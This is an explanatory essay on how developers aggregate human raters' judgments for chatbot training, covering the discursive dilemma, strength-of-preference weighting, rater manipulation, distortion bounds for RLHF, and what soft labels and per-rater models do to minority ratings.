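
Every rater is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive paradox, also known as the discursive dilemma. They proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can always give consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, gives everyone the same say and treats every question the same way.

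A developer therefore has to give priority to either the conclusion or the premises. Voting on the conclusion gives the chatbot a policy that seven of the ten raters support, while voting on the premises gives it the policy of the other three, with a justification each point of which has majority support. Premise voting can favor a minority's view, but only because of how opinions happen to divide, and on another question it could just as easily defeat a minority view that would otherwise have won. The choice arises in practice when people judge both responses and the criteria behind them, as participants did in OpenAI's later work on its Model Spec.

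List and Pettit were concerned with groups such as appointment committees and prize panels, which must decide on designated grounds. Contractors who follow a rating guide are in a similar position, and there is a good case for having them vote on each premise, because the company has told them which grounds count. People asked what they want a chatbot to do have a better claim to have their conclusions counted.

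Voting on each reason separately can overturn a unanimous conclusion. In one example, three raters all think a chatbot should advise a novelist to keep their job. One thinks the book is weak, another that the novelist has too little savings, and the third that publishers have stopped buying this kind of novel. Any one of these reasons would justify the advice, but each rater rejects the other two. Every reason loses by two votes to one, so the chatbot doesn't give the advice all three raters wanted.

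This is spurious unanimity by Mongin's definition, but ignoring the unanimous advice could be a mistake. Suppose the three reasons are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true before the vote, and each rater independently judges each one correctly 70% of the time. After a two-to-one vote against it, a reason still has a 30% chance of being true. The chance that at least one of the three is true is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, so the advice is probably right even though each reason is probably false. If the raters were right 90% of the time, that chance would fall to 27%, and the developer would do better to follow the votes on the reasons.

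## Should strength of feeling count?

Suppose the seven raters in the majority barely care which value the chatbot puts first. They still rank candour first, kindness second and autonomy third, but their weights are now 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The other three keep their weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Candour still wins every vote by seven to three. But if the developer averages the weights, autonomy gets 0.39, kindness 0.33 and candour 0.28, so the minority's favourite comes first.

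If strength of feeling counts, a small group with a lot at stake can outweigh a mild majority that would otherwise win. Counting it doesn't always help a minority, though. A majority with strong feelings wins by a larger margin, and a few people with passionate prejudices gain influence. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have long been deprived often learn to want little, so a group may report mild preferences partly because others have ignored it.

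### One extreme answer

In Forman and Peniwati's example of a reversed unanimous preference, three people compared A1 with A2 on one criterion and answered 1/2, 1/2 and 99. The geometric mean was 2.91, so one person's strong preference for A1 outweighed the other two's weaker preference for A2 on that criterion.

A geometric mean averages logarithms, and the logarithm of 99 is 6.6 times that of 2. One rater who answers 99 therefore outweighs six who answer 1/2. Forman and Peniwati went beyond Saaty's 1-to-9 scale to make the effect obvious, but it also occurs within that scale. If two people answer 1/2 and the third answers 9, the mean is 1.31, and the group still favours A1.

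This may be the right result if the answer is sincere and A2 would be a disaster for the third person, but we can't tell from the number alone whether it would be.

### The incentive to exaggerate

The three dissenters originally rate candour at 1/3 against kindness, and the pooled ratio of candour to kindness for all ten raters is 1.17. If the three answer 1/9 instead, the pooled ratio falls to 0.84. If they also raise autonomy from 6 to 9 against candour, each has a consistency ratio just under 0.05, so their exaggeration passes Saaty's consistency test. The pooled priorities become 0.41 for kindness, 0.37 for candour and 0.22 for autonomy. Kindness has replaced candour, the value the dissenters like least, in first place, although their favourite, autonomy, is still last.

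The seven can respond in the same way. If all ten raters answer 9 or 1/9 on every question, each pooled ratio depends only on how many people are on each side, as in a vote. Anyone who keeps answering honestly then loses influence.

A lower cap limits how much one rater can sway the result by exaggerating. With a maximum of 3, one rater can outweigh one person who answers 1/2, but not two. However, the cap also makes a rater with a very strong view look like one with a moderate view. Taking the median answer removes the incentive to exaggerate on a single question, because it ignores how strongly the dissenters feel. The median for candour against kindness stays at 2 whether they answer 1/3 or 1/9.

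Asking only which response is better doesn't prevent manipulation either. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule that doesn't use chance, isn't a dictatorship, and can choose any of three or more options will sometimes let a voter gain by misreporting a ranking. One method of learning from comparisons, Nash learning, looks for a way of responding that no rival beats more than half the time. Kim and colleagues showed that neither Nash learning nor Borda scoring keeps a group's power to manipulate within a limit tied to its size. This result is weaker evidence of manipulation than it sounds, because a 51% majority that always gets its favourite exceeds the limit without lying.

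In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) proved that one rater who lies strategically can do arbitrarily large damage to the results of existing RLHF methods. They also proved that, in the worst case, a method that gives nobody a reason to lie does worse than the best possible result by a factor equal to the number of raters. A developer may therefore have to accept some risk of manipulation to get a good result from honest raters.

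### What comparisons can reveal

A developer has to measure strength of feeling before counting it, but most preference data contain only choices. Ten raters who don't care whether a reply is blunt or tactful, and choose at random, will split about five to five. A panel with five raters who feel strongly that the reply should be blunt and five who feel strongly that it should be tactful will split the same way. With one choice per rater, the developer can't tell indifference from strong disagreement.

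The choices can also hide which response has more support in total. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and seven choose the blunt reply 71% of the time while three choose the tactful one 99% of the time. Over many questions, each reply wins half the comparisons. But in the formula, 71% corresponds to a lead of 0.90 and 99% to a lead of 4.6, so the leads add up to 6.3 for bluntness and 13.8 for tact. Most of the minority's strength of feeling is lost because someone who already chooses the tactful reply 99% of the time can hardly choose it more often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

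*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this by proving that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. In its model, a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any mix of features. The developer gives each rater a pair that differs in a random mix, then averages the feature differences between the chosen and rejected responses. By symmetry, a rater's choice points on average in the direction of that rater's weights, so the overall average reveals the average rater's weights.

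The difference comes from how Ge and colleagues treat strength of feeling. They scale every rater's list of weights to the same length, which assumes that all raters care equally in total and differ only in what they care about. This is a reasonable way to make the problem solvable, but it rules out the possibility that the three care more than the seven.

Even under this assumption, one comparison per rater doesn't reveal how far opinions spread. If half the raters have the opposite weights to the other half, every question splits evenly, whichever features divide them. If the developer instead asks each rater twice about bluntness, each rater in the opposed camps will take the same side both times, while raters who choose at random will do so only half the time. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough, in principle, to recover the whole distribution of raters'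 weights, though the finer details require many more raters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and, according to Halpern and colleagues, also finds that single comparisons are not enough.

The developer must also record which answers came from the same person, and preference datasets often lack this information. The developer can then lower the scores of responses that divide people, for example by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With the ten raters' original weights, candour averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.23, while kindness gives everyone 0.30. Kindness scores higher if the multiple is above about 0.65.

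A single question can be enough if it asks about strength, such as whether the rater strongly prefers one response. Ge and colleagues show that the share of raters who say yes, across many pairs, identifies the whole distribution of preferences for almost any definition of "strongly". But every rater has to use the same definition, because people who say "strongly" more readily than others would distort the result. The developer also has to control how much the two responses differ.

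Another option is to show raters three responses and ask for the best, which can distinguish between patterns of preference that produce the same pairwise votes. Suppose a chatbot writes two blunt replies and one tactful one, and each wins half its comparisons against each of the others. If people's feelings about the replies are unrelated, each will be the favourite of about a third of raters. If everyone who likes one blunt reply also likes the other, the tactful reply will be the favourite of half the raters, and the blunt ones will split the other half.

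In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove this for a model in which people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution. Infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise data, but only one fits the best-of-three data. They also report better predictions of individual preferences on real datasets. But the normal distribution describes the ten raters poorly, because it puts most people near the middle, whereas the ten form two separate camps.

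Some apparent disagreement may come from the rating form. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split reflects lasting differences between people or a forced choice that hid answers such as "neither". Adding a "no preference" button is an easy way to find some of those answers.

### Recording strength or inferring it

Halpern and colleagues point to response time as another possible indicator of how strongly a rater feels. A quick choice often means one option seemed clearly better. But a rater may also be slow because the responses are long or the question is hard, and raters who know that speed counts can click faster. Response time is probably more useful for estimating strength of feeling across a panel than for deciding how much one person's answer should count.

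On many rating forms, raters already record how much better the preferred response is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers working with the HelpSteer2 data have tried training losses that use these answers. One version multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by its recorded strength. If seven raters call the blunt reply slightly better (1 point each) and three call the tactful one much better (3 points each), the tactful reply wins by nine points to seven. This method counts strength of feeling openly, but it brings back the incentive for raters to exaggerate.

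Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to infer strength from ordinary choices. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, the DPO loss is

−log [1 / (1 + e^(−β × Δ))]

Δ measures how far training has moved the chatbot towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, and β is the assumed strength of the preference. DPO uses the same β, often 0.1, for every comparison. MixDPO averages the expression in brackets over a distribution of β values and learns the shape of that distribution during training.

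Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on three datasets with two small models. It improved one model's overall performance by 11.2 points, and the gains were largest where the inferred strengths varied most. On PRISM, it also made the model favour people's chosen responses more clearly on average across demographic groups, without a loss in the average over all comparisons.

These results are encouraging, but MixDPO learns one range of strengths for the whole dataset and doesn't identify who felt strongly. Its formula also gives less weight to raters' answers that strongly conflict with the chatbot's existing preferences, as if they were weak preferences. This limits the damage from careless clicks, but it can also discount a dissenter's sincere answers, which can look the same.

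### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of not knowing how strongly people feel. Each person's utility for a response is a number from 0 to 1. The distortion of a training method is

the highest achievable average utility / the average utility the method achieves

in the worst case over all populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of what they could have had on average.

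They assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with β (not the same β as in DPO) setting how reliably people choose the response they value more. At β = 5, someone chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but chooses a response that is better by 0.1 only 62% of the time. Nash learning has a worst case of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee better. For Borda scoring, which standard reward learning follows under ideal conditions, the worst case is at most the square of that number, and for large β it is at least about β.

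| β | Nash learning, worst case | Borda scoring, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

At β = 5, Nash learning always achieves at least 39% of the best possible average, while Borda scoring is guaranteed to achieve only 16%. Both guarantees weaken as people choose more reliably. When choices are noisy, people choose a response more often the more strongly they prefer it, but if they always choose their favourite, slight and strong preferences produce the same data.

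The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a minority with intense feelings. With β = 5, suppose two of ten raters value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other eight value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out almost exactly even, although the response the two raters want has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08. A developer with one comparison per rater and many possible responses can only guess which one to choose.

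The figures in the table assume that the developer can pick any response. Real training penalises moving far from the original model, and Gölz and colleagues show that standard RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's limit stays the same. Their example relies on raters seeing a very different mix of responses from the one the original model usually produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) re-examines this result for RLHF with a cap on the size of rewards, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential growth is therefore better treated as a risk of badly matched data than as the expected outcome of training.

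None of these bounds protects a minority, because distortion depends only on the average. With the ten raters' original weights, always putting candour first has a distortion of exactly 1 because it gives the highest average, 0.45, even though the three dissenters get 0.10.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained several methods on one simulated comparison per person, then compared what each of six overlapping groups received with the best fixed choice for that group. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from picking coffees at random. Nash learning raised average welfare across the whole population but made several groups worse off.

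Brodkey and colleagues' own method serves different mixes of responses to different groups and reduced the figure to 1.08. It gives every group at once a guarantee as good as the one Nash learning gives the whole population. But the developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Like other methods based on group averages, it also needs more data on small groups and can miss a minority within a group.

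### Adding utilities or multiplying them

A developer who knew everyone's utilities would still have to choose how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal. The products are not: for two people, they are 4 and 3. Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's utilities, therefore favours the response that treats people equally. (It shares only a name with Nash learning.)

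When raters' scores are multiplied, a rater gains nothing by claiming to care more about everything. If one rater doubles all their numbers, every option's product doubles and the order stays the same. But as with any geometric mean, a rater can still greatly lower an option's rank by scoring it close to zero.

The product also depends on what counts as zero. If everyone's utilities in the survey's example were 10 points higher, the products would be 144 and 143, and the preference for equality would almost vanish. Multiplying also doesn't always protect a minority. With the ten raters' original weights, candour has the highest product, so it still wins.

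### Comparing one person's feelings with another's

In the example at the start of this section, the three dissenters won because the developer made each rater's weights sum to one. The developer could instead rescale each rater's weights so that their favourite value scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0. The averages are then 0.70 for candour, 0.59 for kindness and 0.30 for autonomy, and the majority wins. Both methods can claim to treat people equally, the first by giving every rater the same total and the second by giving every rater the same range, and the raters' answers don't show which is right.

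The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle whether one person is capable of more happiness than another. He retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he believed he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins thought the Brahmin was wrong to rank people this way, but didn't think anyone could prove it scientifically.

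John Harsanyi, another economist, thought that people can make these comparisons and already do. Someone who gives a concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it more has compared two people's feelings. Harsanyi held that people differ because of their biology and experiences, so someone who knew enough about both could judge how an outcome would feel to another person. In papers published in 1953 and 1955, he used this idea to defend adding up utilities. He argued that a rational person choosing a rule for society, with an equal chance of becoming any of its members and having that member's tastes, would pick the rule with the highest average utility. For the ten raters, that means candour, with an average of 0.45.

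Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't need this thought experiment. Suppose each member of a group, and the group as a whole, chooses rationally between gambles, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so the group still has to decide how one person's feelings compare with another's.

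Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem only describe how people choose between gambles. A cautious person may turn down a risky bet even though winning would improve their life as much as losing would harm it. Their utilities reflect that caution, so adding up utilities isn't the same as adding up how well people's lives go. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a sum ignores fairness. If the ten raters were split five to five between candour and autonomy, always putting candour first would average 0.35, and so would tossing a coin between the two, but only the coin toss would give each camp a chance of getting its way.

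The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their place in society would reject the gamble and protect themselves against the worst place, which for the ten raters means choosing kindness. Harsanyi replied that such caution can be absurd, because it would sacrifice enormous benefits for almost everyone to spare the worst-off person a tiny loss. His reply counts against always protecting the worst-off, but it doesn't show that the average is the only alternative.

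T. M. Scanlon questioned whether strength of feeling is the right thing to measure. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), he imagined someone who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to their god. Scanlon argued that however much this person wants the monument, they have a weaker claim to other people's help with building it than to help with getting enough to eat. On this view, a developer should ask what each rater stands to lose. A rater who could lose a livelihood by following the chatbot's advice has a stronger claim than one who merely dislikes its tone, even if the first presses 3 and the second presses 9.

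## What happens to minority ratings in training

A majority vote removes minority ratings before training begins. One remedy is to keep every rating in the training data. Models trained this way often predict more accurately how raters will split, but there is much weaker evidence that keeping every rating gives a dissenting group more influence over the system's final answer.

### Soft labels

A hard label records one answer per item, usually the majority's. A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer. If seven of the ten raters prefer the blunt reply to the tactful one, the hard label is "blunt" and the soft label is 70% blunt, 30% tactful. If p is the model's predicted chance that a rater picks the blunt reply, training on the soft label minimises

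loss = −0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Training on the ten separate ratings has the same lowest point, so a reward model that receives every vote is already learning from soft labels in effect.

The minority's share can disappear again when the system chooses an answer. If it always picks the most likely one, predicting 70% for that answer produces the same output as predicting 100%.

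Soft labels can still change decisions when a model generalises across similar items. Suppose the same phrase appears in three posts, and three raters judge whether each post is hateful. All three say yes to the first post, but only one says yes to each of the others. The majority labels are yes, no and no, so a model that relies on the phrase estimates a one-in-three chance that each post is hateful and predicts no. But five of the nine votes are yes, so a model trained on soft labels predicts yes. With different votes, soft labels could instead change a yes to a no.

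Something like this may explain a result in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which trained models to find arguments that leave a step unstated. Raters disagreed most about the implicit cases, and majority votes tended to label these as not being such arguments. With soft labels, the share of implicit cases the model found rose from 60.8% to 70.6%. The two models also had different training objectives, so soft labels may not account for the whole increase.

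### Five ways to prepare the same ratings

The largest reported benefit of keeping disagreement comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their scores differed about 85% of the time.

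The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small open models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' new responses from 0 to 1. The number of labels for unanimous ratings is an estimate from the overall rate of disagreement:

| Training data | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
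| Average rating, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as using only unanimous ratings did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that inclusive methods improve safety.

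However, the full training set had about three times as many labels as the majority-vote set and about twenty times as many as the unanimous set, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but they don't describe doing so for this comparison.

Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both produce one label per response. Averaging did much better than majority voting and nearly as well as keeping every rating. But an average doesn't show how far the raters disagreed, so the result is stronger evidence for using their numerical ratings instead of counting votes than for keeping dissent separate.

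Majority voting may also have done badly because it was often close to a random choice. With three raters and a five-point scale, all three can give different scores, and the rule then picks one at random. That would explain why majority voting did only slightly better than using one rater.

A less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent minority raters better. In this study, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. If a few raters consider blunt language harmless and useful, a model that avoids it will get a better toxicity score and serve those raters worse. The study measured how far each method moved the models towards one standard, as applied by GPT-4o-mini, but didn't measure how well the models matched outvoted raters.

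### Accuracy against a majority label

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) compared models' predictions with the raters' own labels. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model that predates today's chatbots. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels. The third had a separate output head for each of 106 raters and averaged the heads' predictions.

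| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-rater heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when all three raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Predictions matching a dissenter on disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Overall accuracy was about 69% for all three, which obscured the large gap between posts that raters agreed on and posts they disputed. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot recover what a majority vote discards, and that developers should change how they collect labels. They suggest using a graded scale of harm and recruiting more raters from the communities that posts target, with proper pay and support because the work exposes those raters to abuse.

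"Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority of three people. When they split two to one, a prediction that matches the dissenter counts as an error, so a system that always predicted the dissenter's rating would score zero on those posts.

Three people are also a poor guide to what a larger group thinks. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. If three of them, chosen at random, split two to one, there is a 40% chance that the two hold the minority view. A model that always predicted the larger group's majority view would then match the three raters' majority label only 60% of the time on such posts, which is close to what these models achieved. The gap between agreed and disputed posts may therefore reflect unreliable labels as much as bad models.

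The rate of agreement with dissenters also needs a baseline. A model that reproduced every majority label would never match a dissenter, while one that picked one of the three labels at random would match about a third of the time. Ordinary errors could produce a rate of 29–31%, so that rate is no evidence that dissenters influenced the model.

On disputed posts, the per-rater heads matched the majority 3.4 percentage points less often than the model trained on majority labels, but matched a dissenter only 1.6 points more often. If both figures cover the same posts, the remaining 1.8 points went to a label that none of the three raters had chosen. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the heads pools the raters again. Averaging also gives weight to the predicted opinions of about a hundred people who never saw the post.

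The disputes seem mostly genuine. In 43% of the disputed test posts, raters disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. HateXplain's raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, so Muhumuza and colleagues could check whether raters who disagreed had noticed different things. They measured overlap as the number of words both raters marked divided by the number either marked. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference well within chance. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still disagreed.

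If dissenters had often misread the posts, their highlights should have overlapped less with other people's. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because a short post may contain only one slur to highlight, and a rater can read a post correctly and then click the wrong label. The researchers also couldn't tell cultural differences from personal ones, because they had three raters per post and no information about the raters' backgrounds.

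### Less confidence, but in the wrong places

The clearest improvement in the HateXplain experiment was that the per-rater heads were less confident when they were wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest using low confidence to flag contested posts for human review. That would work only if a model's confidence drops on contested posts in particular.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested this with 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers judged whether every comment was sexist, and across the dataset the raters split on 34% of comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models with hard labels, soft labels and per-rater heads. They measured the distance between a prediction and the raters' votes as

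distance = 2 × |s − ŝ|

where s is the share of raters who called the comment sexist and ŝ is the share the model predicts. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 2 is the worst possible.

Models trained with the three methods predicted the majority's label almost equally well, with average F1 scores between 75.1 and 75.5. The average distance fell from 0.508 with hard labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with per-rater heads. But the change in distance was statistically clear in only five of sixteen comparisons, and in one of those five the distance increased.

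Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. Suppose a model trained on hard labels predicts 95% for two comments, one that all three raters called sexist and one that only two did. The distances from the votes are 0.10 and 0.57. If soft labels lower both predictions to 80%, the distances become 0.40 and 0.27. The second prediction improves as much as the first worsens, and because the two are still identical, they don't show which comment divided the raters.

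The trained models were poor at finding contested comments. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, they ranked the contested one as more uncertain 58–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much simpler model based on individual words did so 59–60% of the time. The per-rater heads disagreed with one another on 21–33% of comments, close to the raters' own rate of 25–34%, but often not on the same comments as the raters. A company that sent only low-confidence comments to human moderators would therefore miss many contested ones.

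Much of the improvement from soft labels doesn't require dissenting ratings. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram. Five people rated each comment for severity, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. A model trained on majority labels was far too confident. The researchers divided its raw scores by a single number, chosen so that its confidence matched how often it predicted the majority label. This adjustment closed half the gap between the model's error and the lowest error possible with five raters per comment.

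The correction used no information about how raters split. Adjusting the predictions with the raters' full splits closed 67% of the gap, and training the model on those splits as well raised this to 70%. On two other datasets, training on the splits likewise added only a few percentage points. A developer who sees a soft-label model match the raters more closely should therefore check how much of the improvement comes from the model being less confident overall. Bisharat and colleagues also found that the model's uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying contested comments.

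### Whose judgments the output follows

A prediction of how raters will split doesn't identify who is on each side. Bisharat and colleagues studied a set of possibly ironic posts and found that most men and most women reached opposite verdicts on 26% of them. A model trained on soft labels predicted both groups' judgments slightly better than a corrected majority-label model did. But its error was still 0.038 larger for women than for men, compared with a gap of 0.037 for the majority-label model. The gap remained because a single shared model makes one prediction per post, regardless of who is reading it.

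Two systems with similar scores can also agree more with different raters. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the raters' definition of sexism and a few examples, then asked it to judge the same comments. Its F1 score on the three dialects combined was 79.9, versus 77.1 for the better of the two models trained on majority labels. When only one of the three raters had called a comment sexist, GPT-5.6 Terra also called it sexist 51–59% of the time.

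This happened because the model was quicker to call comments sexist, though it may look like respect for minority opinion. Between 71% and 86% of its errors were false alarms. Two of the Moroccan raters called just over half the test comments sexist, and GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with them 83–85% of the time. The third called only 35% sexist, and the model agreed with that rater 73% of the time. The trained models' agreement with the three raters varied by no more than three percentage points.

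GPT-5.6 Terra also labeled some comments sexist when the raters all agreed they were not. Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 89 false alarms that both trained models had avoided, and found that 35 were religious advice or instructions about modesty. All three raters had judged 23 of those comments not sexist. A developer who replaces raters with a general-purpose model may therefore adopt a standard that none of the raters holds.

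GPT-5.6 Terra made fewer errors on the Saudi and Egyptian comments when asked to imitate a particular rater, with eight of that rater's labels as examples. But on the Moroccan comments, where raters differed most in how often they saw sexism, its error rate rose from 20.6% to 23.7%. Each dialect had only three raters, too few to represent the range of opinion in a country.

Even if a model predicted everyone's judgment perfectly, the developer would still need a rule for choosing the output. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the year of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. A system that always returns the most popular answer would give only one of these dates, although both are reasonable.

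Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether chatbot responses were acceptable. Each of 107 prompts had three responses, which three people judged. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most raters accepted. This is weaker evidence of competing cultural views than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses, and random approvals at that rate would have given about 80% of prompts two or more acceptable responses. The study still shows that recording only winners can be misleading, since responses in the third position won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings.

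### Measuring a minority's influence

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. The competition used two kinds of measure. One compares a model's predicted split with the raters' actual split, as Bazaid and Zubiaga's distance does. The other counts the model's errors in predicting each rater's answer.

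Both are more informative than accuracy against a majority label, but neither shows by itself whether a minority affects the output. Suppose three systems have to choose between candour and autonomy, and the ten raters split seven to three:

| System | Accuracy against majority label | Distance from raters' split | Output matches each of the seven | Output matches each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
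| Predicts 100% candour and always chooses it | 100% | 0.60 | 100% | 0% |
| Predicts a 70/30 split and always chooses candour | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Predicts a 70/30 split and chooses in those proportions | 70% | 0 | 70% | 30% |

The second system predicts the split perfectly, but the three dissenting raters get no more from it than from the first. The third system gives them a share of the output and has the lowest accuracy.

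An average error across raters can also be misleading. For the first two systems, the average mismatch between output and rater is 30%, but the mismatch is 0% for seven raters and 100% for the other three. Developers should therefore report how often the final output matches each rater or dissenting group, and report results on contested questions separately. The highest achievable match rate is usually below 100%, because people don't always give the same answer when asked again.

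The choice of test questions can also hide minority views. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, compared reward models trained on different selections of raters' labels. The trained models did hardly any better than an untrained one when tested against a single rater's choices, but clearly better when tested on pairs where several raters agreed. Testing on agreed pairs is a sensible way to check whether training worked at all, but it leaves out every question on which a minority could be outvoted.

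A more direct test is to retrain the model without the dissenters' ratings and compare the outputs. If they differ no more than the outputs of two ordinary training runs, the ratings had no detectable influence. In a related experiment, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on women's and men's ratings. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. This shows that a group can shape a model's behaviour when it supplies all the data, but not how much influence it would have if it supplied three ratings in ten.

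Retraining can't recover disagreement that raters never recorded. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people writing labels to checking labels suggested by a model. These workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. A developer could keep every rating from such a project and still have very few minority judgments to train on.
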